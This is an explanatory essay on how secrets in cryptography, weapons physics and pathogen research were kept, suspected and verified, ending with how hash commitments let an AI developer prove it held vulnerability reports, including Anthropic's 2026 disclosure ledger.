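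Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and armed forces struggled to distribute huge numbers of keys safely. James Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone, including him, thought this was unavoidable. Then he read a wartime Bell Telephone report about a phone system in which the person receiving a call added noise to the line and subtracted it afterwards, so an eavesdropper heard only noise. This worked because the receiver took part in hiding the message, and Ellis realised that written codes could use the same principle. In January 1970 he proved that such a system was possible in theory, but he didn't know enough number theory to find a practical one.

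His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973. The receiver picks two prime numbers, say 3 and 11, keeps them secret and announces their product, 33. To send the number 2, the sender raises it to the 33rd power, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, which is 8. Someone who knows the two primes can easily work back from 8 to 2. Anyone else first has to split 33 into its factors, which is trivial here but impractical when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

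| Idea | Inside GCHQ | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret key | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |
| A method based on factoring | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 |
| A way for two people to agree on a key in the open | Williamson, written up in August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 |

GCHQ kept all this secret until December 1997, when it published Ellis's account as part of what a spokesman called a "pan-governmental drive for openness" (*NY Times on history of public key crypto*, 1997). Ellis had died less than a month earlier. His original papers stayed classified until 2016 (The Register, *GCHQ*, 2016).

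Outsiders hardly suspected that intelligence agencies had already discovered public-key cryptography in secret. Whitfield Diffie, one of its public inventors, first heard a hint of this in the early 1980s, after Admiral Bobby Inman claimed in a speech that the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, had discovered it in the early 1970s. According to the press article *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, Diffie accepted the British claim when it came, but nobody has substantiated Inman's. GCHQ could produce dated papers containing the mathematics, while Inman offered only his word.

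Ellis wrote that his profession normally reveals such secrets only once "no further benefit can be obtained from continued secrecy". By his dates, GCHQ was alone with the basic idea for six years, and for the next 21 it was mainly hiding that it had discovered it first. ETHW's *Invention of Public-key Cryptography* points out that by the time GCHQ disclosed this, credit had already gone to the people who rediscovered the idea. The case supports the suspicion that a state can hide a major discovery for decades without anyone noticing. It also shows how little that secrecy can achieve once other capable people are working on the same problem.

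### DES: wrong about the tables, right about the key

While GCHQ was keeping its discovery secret, American researchers were accusing the NSA of sabotaging a public encryption method. The US National Bureau of Standards wanted a single way to encrypt unclassified government data. It chose an IBM design and adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks then used for decades to protect money transfers.

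IBM published the whole method but not the reasoning behind it. Critics were most suspicious of eight tables, called S-boxes, which scramble the data. They thought the NSA might have altered the tables to create a trap door only it could use. They also thought the key was too short. At a workshop in September 1977, IBM replied that the NSA had asked it not to discuss some sensitive information that had come up in testing. This was true, but IBM could have given the same answer if it had agreed to a trap door.

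The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (1978) concluded in *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* that the NSA had not tampered with the standard's design, although it had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes and had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough. The committee published only a four-page summary of a classified study, so sceptics had to trust the committee as well as the NSA, and the dispute continued.

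Two outsiders, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, provided the evidence that settled the main charge. In 1990 they published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has two messages encrypted that differ in a known way. DES mixes the same secret key into both, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares them and can follow the difference through the S-boxes. If some differences come out much more often than others, the attacker can use them to work out parts of the key.

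The attack broke several other ciphers but worked badly against DES. Coppersmith (1994) explained why in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. IBM's team had known about the attack by 1974 and had designed the cipher's tables to resist it. They required that, for any given difference between two inputs to a table, no more than 8 of the 32 possible input pairs produce the same difference between the outputs. An attacker therefore has at most a one-in-four chance of predicting the output difference at each table, and has to be right at many tables over the cipher's 16 rounds. The attack needs about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted by the target's own machine. IBM had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA because the technique would have worked against many other countries' codes.

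Don Coppersmith helped design DES, so he had an interest in defending it, but the tables are public and anyone can check that they follow the rules he listed. The secrecy that had raised suspicion was protecting a strength in the design. Landau (2000), in *Standing the Test of Time*, notes that a second attack, which Mitsuru Matsui discovered 18 years after the government proposed DES, seems to have been new to everyone, including the designers, and the tables resisted it less well.

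The complaint about the key's length was sound. A DES key has 56 bits, which allows about 72 quadrillion combinations, and an attacker with enough computers can try them all. In the 1970s, Diffie and his colleague Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could do this in about a day. In 1998, the EFF built a machine that cost $250,000 and used it to break a message in 56 hours.

IBM said it had shortened the key from 64 bits to leave room for bits that detect copying errors. Documents declassified since then give a different account. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) reports that the NSA had asked for 48 bits and that the two sides compromised on 56. Each additional bit doubles the work of trying every key. At the same speed, EFF's machine would have needed about 13 minutes for a 48-bit key and 20 months for a 64-bit one.

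In 1979 Inman, then the NSA's director, called the allegation that his agency had tampered with DES to weaken it "totally false". He was right about the tables, which the agency had strengthened, but misleading about the key, which it had weakened. He has since acknowledged that the agency wanted a code that would stop business rivals but not a country determined to break it. Outsiders would have done better to judge the charges about the tables and the key separately.

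### Dual_EC: a back door in plain sight

The critics' basic fear came true thirty years later. In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), successor to the bureau that adopted DES, approved four ways of generating the unpredictable numbers computers need to make secret keys. One of these, Dual_EC, came from the NSA. It was thousands of times slower than the alternatives, and its output was not quite random.

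Dual_EC uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on a mathematical curve. The generator holds a secret number *s*. It multiplies *Q* by *s* to produce its output and multiplies *P* by *s* to produce its next secret number. Working backwards from the output to *s* is impractical. But there is always some number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*, and a person who knows *d* can multiply the output by it:

*d* × (*sQ*) = *s* × (*dQ*) = *sP*

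This gives the generator's next secret number, which determines all its later output. The generator drops 16 bits of each output, but an attacker can recover them by trying 65,536 possibilities. Whoever chose the two points could easily have chosen *d* first.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained this publicly in August 2007. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number, and kept the standard. In *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, Schneier advised against using the generator but could not see why the NSA wanted it. He thought the flaw was so obvious that the generator made "no sense as a trap door".

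In September 2013 classified NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden and reported in newspapers appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness in the random number generator Dual_EC. That December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA 10 million dollars to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly building in a flawed generator. NIST withdrew Dual_EC in 2014.

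Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, also draw on emails released through freedom-of-information requests. In October 2004 a NIST employee asked where *Q* came from. A colleague at a private company replied that it was in essence the public half of a key whose other half was private. He added that *Q* could have been generated in a way that avoided this, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

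That refusal would have been the best evidence available before the leaks if outsiders had known about it. Generating *Q* openly would have taken almost no effort and revealed no secrets, so the NSA could not claim the kind of harm that explained its silence about DES. NIST allowed users to choose their own points, but products that did so could not get the government certificate that many buyers required.

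Nobody outside the NSA has produced *d*. Bernstein and colleagues helped show that the back door works by putting their own points into real software, and in one RSA product they recovered the secret number in under three seconds. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that the agency had wanted Dual_EC in the standard for its own use and expected nobody else to choose it. His account fits poorly with the reported payment to RSA. The related website Project Bullrun leaves open whether the designers intended a back door. A back door certainly exists, and the memos, emails and payment together make it very likely that the NSA meant to use it.

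### Secret aircraft and flying saucers

Secrecy can also lead people to believe false explanations that are much stranger than the secret itself. Gerald Haines, a US government historian, described an example in a 1997 account of the CIA's role in the study of unidentified flying objects. The agency began testing the U-2 spy plane in 1955. It flew above 60,000 feet, when airliners flew at 10,000 to 20,000, and its silver wings reflected sunlight when the sky below was already dark. Pilots and people on the ground reported bright objects at heights they thought no aircraft could reach. Air Force investigators could check the reports against U-2 flight records, but they told the public that the witnesses had seen ice crystals or other natural effects.

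Haines wrote that spy planes accounted for more than half of all UFO reports from the late 1950s through the 1960s. He based this on later estimates by CIA officials who had worked on the planes, and he gave no count of matched cases. Bruce Maccabee, a physicist who worked for the Navy and studied UFO reports, objected that Air Force statistics don't show the jump in sightings that the claim implies. They record 1,501 reports in 1952, three years before the U-2 flew, and 545 in 1955. The next large peak, in 1957, followed the launch of Sputnik. Many reports also describe objects close to the ground, which a U-2 at 60,000 feet can't explain. The planes surely caused some sightings, and the government did mislead people about them, but the claim that they caused more than half is poorly supported.

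Belief in hidden alien technology survived the Cold War. In 2024 the Pentagon's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office published a review of government records going back to 1945. The review found no evidence that any official investigation had confirmed a sighting of extraterrestrial technology. It traced many claims about secret programmes to a small group of people who repeated them to one another, and found that some witnesses had misunderstood real classified projects.

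In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that this review had left out some of what the office had found. A retired Air Force colonel had told the office that in the 1980s he gave faked photographs of flying saucers to the owner of a bar near Area 51, the test site in Nevada, to distract attention from the stealth fighter. The newspaper also reported that for decades some officers who joined secret Air Force programmes received a false briefing about a project to copy alien craft, apparently as an initiation prank. Superiors ordered them never to mention it, and some still believed it many years later. The Pentagon acknowledged that its office had found fake materials of this kind and said it planned to cover them in a later report.

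People who suspected officials of lying about UFOs were therefore right, but as far as any evidence shows, they were wrong about what the lies concealed. The prank weakens testimony that usually seems strong, because an officer with a real security clearance could sincerely describe a programme that never existed. The omission from the 2024 review also gave people who already distrusted the office a good reason to doubt the rest of its findings.

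### Telling true suspicions from false ones

Motive is a poor guide to which suspicions are true. The light-bulb makers stood to gain from shorter-lived bulbs, but oil companies would also have gained from suppressing a miracle carburettor if one had existed. The NSA had much the same reason to weaken the tables in DES as it had to weaken Dual_EC. Official denials are also a poor guide, since Inman's denial was partly true but a guilty agency would have issued one too.

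Critics of Dual_EC could write down how the back door worked, and other mathematicians could check it without access to any secret. Critics of the DES tables could only point out that IBM was keeping its reasons to itself, though their more specific claim, that a machine of a certain price could try every key, turned out to be sound. For someone who suspects an AI company of secretly weakening its model's answers, a repeatable test in which the model does worse on one subject than on comparable ones is likewise much better evidence than the company's silence.

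Suspicions of a long-held secret are also less plausible when other people could find the same thing independently. Outsiders took six years to reinvent Ellis's idea and about sixteen to rediscover differential cryptanalysis. If an organisation has allegedly hidden an ability for longer than that while well-funded rivals looked for it, the ability probably doesn't exist. A secret kept for a few months or years is much easier to believe. So is a secret agreement to make a product worse, because the product may still look normal to each buyer. Such agreements tend to leave records of contracts, fines or payments, and such records exposed both the light-bulb makers and the NSA's dealings with RSA.

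Famous cases can't show how often suspicions of suppressed technology turn out to be right. Suppose people have voiced 1,000 such suspicions, of which 50 are true. A true one has a 40% chance of becoming famous, because a scandal follows, and a false one has a 2% chance, because it makes a good story. Then 20 true cases and 19 false ones would become famous. A reader who knew only these would conclude that about half of all such suspicions are right, when the real share is one in 20.

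The list can also be wrong in the other direction, because the best-kept secrets never enter it. GCHQ's would be missing if the agency had not decided to publish. Even the known cases are hard to count, because DES could be recorded as a false suspicion about its tables, a true one about its key, or both. The cases here are a biased selection too, since each is well known for its clear or colourful ending.

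## When scientists held back dangerous results

Scientists have sometimes held back their own results because they feared what others would do with them. Their reasons are closer to those AI developers give than a spy agency's or a light-bulb maker's reasons for secrecy are. These scientists had to convince others that the danger was real, and often persuade their rivals to keep quiet as well.

### Szilard's appeal for silence

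Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began thinking in 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that breaks up sets off others. Two years later he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Britain's leading physicists thought his reaction unworkable, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind. They also suspected him of wanting money, because he had patented the idea. But Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret*, a history based on the participants' papers, that Szilard had taken out the patent to control how people used his work rather than to make money, and had persuaded the British government to keep it secret.

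In January 1939 Szilard learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on this quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst.

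On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris. He suggested that perhaps physicists should take steps to prevent publication, and promised a cable if the Americans agreed on any. He later remembered the letter as firmer than it was, and said he had told Joliot that nobody should publish if the neutrons were detected. Fermi also wrote to Joliot that week and didn't mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French team published its finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

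The Columbia group had reached the same result by mid-March, as German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. It sent its papers to the journal *Physical Review* but asked the editor not to print them yet. Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled Paris to propose a fuller plan. Physicists would keep submitting papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would wait to print them until it was clear they would do no harm. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to hold back its papers, and Niels Bohr went along despite doubting that anyone could keep the secret.

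Joliot refused. His team later recalled several reasons. He believed in open science, and the team needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They could not believe that every laboratory would honour a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting, and they expected copies to leak to Germany. An American press release had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had made the same discovery first. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account, instead attributes his refusal to a letter that an American had sent to *Physical Review* before everyone had joined the agreement. In both accounts, the French had reason to think the Americans weren't keeping to their own proposal.

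Weart found that only the Paris and Columbia teams were doing this kind of experiment, but both teams believed that physicists everywhere were racing to find these neutrons. The agreement failed partly because neither team knew how few people had to keep it.

Columbia then released its papers. In April Joliot's team estimated that each split freed between three and four neutrons. Columbia had estimated about two, and the true figure is about 2.5, so the team's estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was. It convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany warned their governments, which began supporting research.

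### What the missing papers revealed

After war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the United States continued. When Szilard asked the US government to intervene, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard had already held back a paper of his own. George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, then asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon was a suitable material for a reactor. Fermi had lost his temper when Szilard suggested this, but he agreed to Pegram's request.

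German physicists later mismeasured the same property of carbon and turned to a much scarcer material, which they never got enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Nobody can test that, but the episode shows that withholding a single number can matter when a rival is likely to get it wrong.

In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a result that fission researchers considered far too revealing, and protests came even from Britain. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had just become chairman of a small committee on uranium papers at the National Research Council. On his own initiative, he asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee let harmless papers through and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the sensitive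 papers eventually, with their original dates and a tribute to their authors' public spirit. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any government involvement.

Breit's plan protected the authors' credit and gave some colleagues access, but it set no date for release. In April 1946, after the war, *Physical Review* received a letter about publishing the withheld research. According to a statement from that year quoted in APS News (2024), the army wished to "modify the existing secrecy restrictions" where it could do so safely.

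By then, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had already inferred the reason for the silence. Flyorov, who was serving as a lieutenant, had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by anything. In 1942 he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a nuclear weapon and wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet research resume, according to Scientific Russia's short biography, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

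Flyorov could draw this conclusion because he knew how much physicists used to publish. Suppose that journals had carried three relevant papers a month, appearing at random. The chance of finding none in two months of issues would be about 1 in 400. If they had carried only one every four months, the chance would be about 61%, and the gap would be weak evidence. The gap could also have had other causes, since many physicists had left their usual work for other wartime projects such as radar. But coincidence was an unlikely explanation for the same silence from physicists in several countries who had recently published on fission.

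Flyorov's letter about the missing papers may have had little effect on the Soviet bomb programme. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, report that Soviet intelligence had learned of the British and American efforts soon after Germany invaded in June 1941. Stalin's government therefore had better evidence than a gap in the journals. From that gap, Flyorov could infer that a programme probably existed and what it was about, but not how far it had got or which methods worked.

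If an AI company regularly published its models' scores on a dangerous task and then suddenly stopped, it would give rivals a similar clue. Silence from a company that had never published such scores would reveal much less. Letting harmless papers through, as Breit did, could make such a gap less obvious, but evidently too few appeared to fool Flyorov.

### Bird flu and the search for a way to share

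By 2011, the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, though that figure misses people with mild cases who never saw a doctor. It seldom spread between people. That year, Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately reported that they had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans.

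Fouchier meant to publish the details in full, yet much of the alarm came from him. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". When an AI company withholds a model, the company itself usually claims that the model is dangerous, so critics can suspect it of using the claim to justify the secrecy. There was less reason to suspect Fouchier of this, because he wanted to publish.

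The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel set up after the 2001 anthrax attacks, to review both papers. The board had no legal power over publication (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In December 2011 all 23 members voted to recommend that the journals remove the details needed to repeat the work and give them only to researchers with a legitimate need. The authors and the journals, *Science* and *Nature*, agreed, but *Science* insisted that the government first provide a "written, transparent plan" for getting the details to responsible scientists who asked for them (Holtcamp 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*).

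The government never produced a workable plan. Ken Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that "no agency was willing to take it on". Under a policy dating from 1985, the United States could only leave basic research open or classify it. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that classification was impractical because the scientists had done the work in an open setting. *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research of Concern* (Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, 2013) recounts that the board eventually learned that export controls, among other factors, required the authors to publish everything or nothing.

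Health officials in countries where the virus was circulating were among those who most needed the details. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 ended with 22 scientists and officials from 11 countries calling for full publication. The board itself worried that other countries would adopt the insider reading and think the United States was keeping useful health information from them.

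The board met again on 29 and 30 March. It read revised papers, questioned the authors, and considered a classified security briefing and unpublished data on the virus in the wild. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority and minority views on the revised papers. The majority concluded that the papers did not seem to describe a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, and thought the information could help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. The minority concluded from Fouchier's manuscript that his altered viruses appeared to be as harmful as the original strain, and that someone could soon misuse the information. It also doubted that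 existing surveillance was good enough to benefit from it quickly. Both sides agreed that the United States urgently needed a way to share sensitive results with selected people.

Outsiders could not judge who was right, because some of the evidence was unpublished or classified. They also couldn't be sure why the board had changed its mind. In its official findings, the board emphasised the science and the benefits of sharing, but Berns said that "they couldn't make redaction work". If he was right, the board was partly choosing between publishing everything and publishing nothing, so its second vote is weaker evidence that it had exaggerated the danger in December.

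The government accepted the recommendation in April, and the papers appeared in May and June. Officials also began to review risky research before funding it, since a finished manuscript is very hard to contain. Six years later, Lewis, Millett and colleagues considered the argument over publication largely unresolved (*Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, 2018). They also warned that a loud public dispute at a late stage can show malicious people which work experts find most dangerous.

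### The botulinum toxin that existing medicine could treat

In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on a botulinum toxin found in a sample from a sick baby. Botulinum toxin paralyses its victims and is the most poisonous substance known. Scientists knew of seven types, each with its own antitoxin. Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health reported an eighth, type H, and found that none of the existing antitoxins worked against it in mice.

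Scientists who found a new botulinum toxin proposed withholding its genetic sequence, which might help someone make it, until an antitoxin existed. The journal waived its usual rule that authors must deposit such data in a public database. CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* reported that David Relman, a member of the national biosecurity board, thought the approach had merit but warned that it could only gain time and would harm research if scientists used it casually.

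That December, Relman also joined Casadevall and four other scientists and editors in praising the decision in print as "an example of responsible scientific journalism". But they asked how other scientists would get the data to confirm the finding, and whether the secrecy had an end date. Their praise came before the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had the bacterium and could test whether the danger was as great as the researchers who reported the finding believed.

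The CDC had first asked for the bacterium in 2011, and officials from several agencies repeated the request at a meeting with Arnon in May 2012. They wanted to test whether the antitoxin in the national emergency stockpile would work. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) describes emails in which one official threatened to "declare defeat" over what might be a serious gap in the country's defences. The CDC received the bacterium in January 2014. A German researcher who asked for the sequence said Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin.

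Other specialists had doubts even without the material. Johnson (2014), in *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*, noted that the bacterium also produced a larger amount of a known toxin, so it was hard to tell which toxin was killing the mice. He thought the published results pointed to a hybrid of two known types. He was right, but he couldn't confirm it without the sequence or the strain.

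By December 2014, researchers had found that the part of the toxin that attacks nerve cells resembles type F, while the part that the antitoxin recognises resembles type A. GBH's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported that the stockpiled antitoxin protected mice and that cell tests gave the same result. Government scientists published the sequence that month. The CDC corrected the main claim less than a year after receiving the bacterium, which it had waited at least two years to get.

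The rule for ending the secrecy had made this delay more likely. The researchers would release the sequence once an antitoxin existed. One had existed all along, but other laboratories could not discover this without the bacterium and the sequence. A condition for release is therefore a poor safeguard if the withholding prevents others from checking whether it has been met. An AI company would create the same problem if it promised to release a model once outside defences were strong enough but didn't let defenders test them against the model.

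The mistake seems to have been honest. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, guessed that the California team had used an older antitoxin that had lost strength. Arnon's letters to the journal show that he worried about hackers and kept the sequence off hard drives, which fits real fear better than a search for publicity. But whatever he intended, he also kept his rivals from working on the toxin.

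Statements by the journal and the California health department made Arnon's decision to withhold the toxin's gene sequence look better supported than it was. The journal's editors wrote that a government committee had "reviewed and approved" submission of the papers. Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, replied for the US health department that officials had never received the manuscripts and had not recommended withholding the sequence. The California department admitted that it had wrongly told the media that federal agencies were behind the decision, and Arnon told the editors that those agencies were not behind it. One of the editors told NPR that the journal had taken no part in the talks with the government, so readers who trusted its account were relying on second-hand information.

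The correction left some reason for concern about the toxin. In *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060*, Fan, Barash and colleagues (2019) concluded that the antitoxin works less well against it than against ordinary type A, and that one dose might not be enough for some patients. Arnon and another member of the original team co-wrote the paper, so they had an interest in showing that their concern had some basis. Still, doctors can give patients more of the antitoxin, which is very different from having no treatment that works.

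Paul Keim, who had chaired the national board during the H5N1 dispute, defended publishing a warning without the sequence. But he objected to how slowly the data were shared, and to withholding the whole sequence from qualified laboratories that could have signed confidentiality agreements. In a commentary that CIDRAP summarised in 2015, he suggested giving such data to a third party with no stake in the research, or setting a deadline for the authors to release it. Either step would make it harder for scientists to use a security concern, even a real one, to keep competitors out.

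### Asilomar and the problem of judging one's own case

Keim had earlier called the H5N1 dispute "an Asilomar moment", referring to a 1975 meeting that many scientists regard as a model of self-regulation. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about new methods of joining DNA from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until researchers understood the hazards better or had found ways to stop the products from spreading. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, but that some experiments should still wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules in 1976 and later relaxed them as the risks appeared smaller.

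Berg and his colleagues were postponing research rather than hiding results, so they could publish their reasons and the conditions for starting again, and outsiders could follow the argument. But the people who decided whether those conditions had been met were mostly biologists who wanted to do the experiments. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they were making public policy in private. The organisers also left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans largely off the agenda.

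Critics made the same complaint about H5N1. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers promised to pause their work for 60 days. According to Epstein, they extended the pause to about a year, then ended it themselves after leading members of the group declared that the conditions for resuming "have been met in some countries". Richard Ebright, a microbiologist who thought nobody should have done the experiments, said of such researchers: "Left to their own devices, they will disregard the public interest."

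| Case | Who decided | What outsiders could check | How others read it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | Physicists, then Breit's committee | Well-equipped laboratories could repeat the work | As futile; later as a sign of a bomb project | Army moved to ease secrecy in 1946 |
| H5N1 | Authors and journals, on a US board's advice | Little before publication | As caution, or as keeping health information from other countries | Both papers published in 2012 |
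| Botulinum toxin | The discoverers, with the journal's consent | Very little until the CDC got the bacterium in 2014 | As responsible, then as obstructive | Existing antitoxin worked; sequence published |
| Asilomar | Mostly biologists | The reasons and conditions for restarting | As a model, or as policy made in private | Official rules in 1976, later relaxed |

Independent access settled the botulinum dispute because the main question, whether the antitoxin worked, was factual. It did less to settle the dispute over H5N1. The board's members had the papers, the authors and a classified briefing, and a third of them still disagreed with the rest about Fouchier's paper, partly because they had to predict who might misuse it and who would benefit. An outside test of an AI model could likewise confirm what the model can do and still leave experts divided over whether to release it.

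Some scientists underestimated the danger of their own results, and others overestimated it. Joliot wanted to be first and to raise money for nuclear power, and he underestimated how soon a bomb was possible. Arnon overestimated the danger of his toxin, and the secrecy left his team with little competition in studying it. An AI company has an interest in both releasing and withholding a model, because it can earn money by releasing it and gain an advantage over its rivals by keeping it.

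## Proving possession without disclosure: hash commitments and checkable results

Other laboratories could not test Arnon's claim about the toxin until he shared the bacterium. An AI developer with a dangerous document, such as a description of a software flaw, is in a slightly better position because it can publish a hash of the document now to prove later that it had it all along. GCHQ had no such proof in 1997 and had to support its claim to public-key cryptography with dated papers from its own files.

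In 1610 Galileo announced a discovery about Saturn as a string of scrambled letters, so that he could claim it later without giving it away. Johannes Kepler rearranged the letters into a sentence about two moons of Mars. Because the letters fit two different discoveries, they were poor proof of either. Modern cryptographers avoid this weakness with a hash commitment.

### How a hash commitment works

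A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. The function is public, so anyone can run it. The usual commitment scheme is written *c* = H(*r*, *m*) and has five steps.

1. The developer writes the document, *m*, and generates a long random number, *r*. It keeps both secret.

2. It runs the hash function H on the two together and gets the code *c*.

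3. It publishes *c* where other people will see it and keep copies.

4. Once disclosure is safe, it publishes *m* and *r*.

5. Anyone can run H on them and compare the result with *c*.

If the codes match, the developer had the document when it published *c*. This works only if the commitment is hiding, meaning nobody can work out anything about *m* from *c*, and binding, meaning the developer can't find a different document that gives the same *c*.

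The random number *r* matters when someone could guess the document. Suppose a company commits to a one-line test result, either "the model passed" or "the model failed". Without *r*, a reader could hash both sentences and see which one matches the published code. A form that names one of 10,000 programs, one of 50 types of flaw and one of 4 levels of severity has only 2 million versions, and a laptop could try them all in seconds. If *r* has 256 random bits, the reader would also have to guess *r*, which has more possible values than anyone could try.

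In April 2026 Anthropic used a version of the hash function SHA-3 that produces 224-bit codes. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they were relying on preimage resistance, the difficulty of working back from a code to a document. A binding commitment also requires collision resistance, the difficulty of finding any two documents with the same code, because otherwise a cheat could prepare a matching pair before publishing anything. Finding such a pair would take about 2¹¹² attempts, or more than 100 trillion years at a trillion attempts a second. As far as anyone knows, SHA-3 has both properties, so the slip makes no practical difference.

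A hash does not contain a date. If the developer publishes the hash on a page the developer can edit, the only proof of when it was published is a copy someone else saved.

### The fifteen hashes of April 2026

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues published 15 hashes of vulnerability reports and working attacks, whose targets included web browsers, a smartphone and cryptographic software. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document behind it, but conceded in a footnote that a hash doesn't "prove anything about the contents of these files", which "could be empty".

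On the day of the announcement, the hashes were almost no evidence that the ability existed, because a bluffer could easily have published 15 hashes that looked just as impressive. The bluff would be exposed only when the hashes had to be opened, so a commitment is worth little without a firm date for opening it.

The newsletter *Phase Shift* gave the hashes more credit, listing them among the "non-technical heuristics" that had made Anthropic's claims seem worth taking seriously. In De Fine Licht's experiment on transparency, people similarly judged openness mainly by cues. *Phase Shift* also cited Anthropic's admissions of failure, which are a better reason for trust because a company seeking only publicity would rather leave them out.

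Even an opened hash doesn't show who or what found the flaw, because a human expert or an older model could have written the same report. When the flyingpenguin blogger raised this possibility about one of the showcased flaws, Carlini replied with a personal assurance, which a hash could not have verified.

### The disclosure ledger

On 22 May Anthropic opened a public ledger of hashes for flaws that its models had found in open-source software. Each hash commits the company to a structured record. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the record includes the program, the exact version of its code, the location and type of the flaw, a description, steps to reproduce it and severity ratings. After Anthropic publishes a record, anyone can download it, compute its hash and compare that hash with the one in the ledger. Anthropic specifies the record's exact layout, including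 field order and spacing, because one extra space would change the hash.

The record also contains a hash of the file that demonstrates the attack, so Anthropic can publish the report, keep the attack secret, and still prove to a chosen expert which file it had. But if Anthropic left a field blank when it computed the hash, the hash doesn't cover what it writes there later.

The dates in the ledger are less reliable than the hashes. According to a repost of the original page, Anthropic wrote in May that the ledger would allow proof of each finding's "commitment date". By November, the page included a warning that this date comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. Outsiders can rely only on the day when someone outside the company saw the hash. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*,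 a message to a security mailing list, recorded 1,611 entries in the ledger's first days. Anthropic also publishes a hash of each dated snapshot of its figures, so anyone who saves that hash can detect later changes to the snapshot.

The dashboard that accompanies the ledger, from Anthropic (2026), gives these figures for 2 November.

| Figure | What it counts | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 37,966 candidates | Possible flaws that Claude models produced | Outside firms have reviewed only about a sixth |
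| 6,009 confirmed, of 6,376 reviewed | Flaws that outside security firms judged real | Anthropic engaged the firms and gives priority to severe flaws |
| 5,087 reported | Findings sent to the people who maintain the software | 3,225 went without the firms' review |
| 629 patched | Reported flaws that maintainers have fixed | Fixes take time, and users may not have installed them |
| 7,349 ledger entries | Published hashes | Some are withdrawn or duplicates |

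The number of candidates shows how much the models produce, but little about how often they are right. It also includes findings by older Claude models going back to November 2025, so it doesn't measure what Mythos Preview added.

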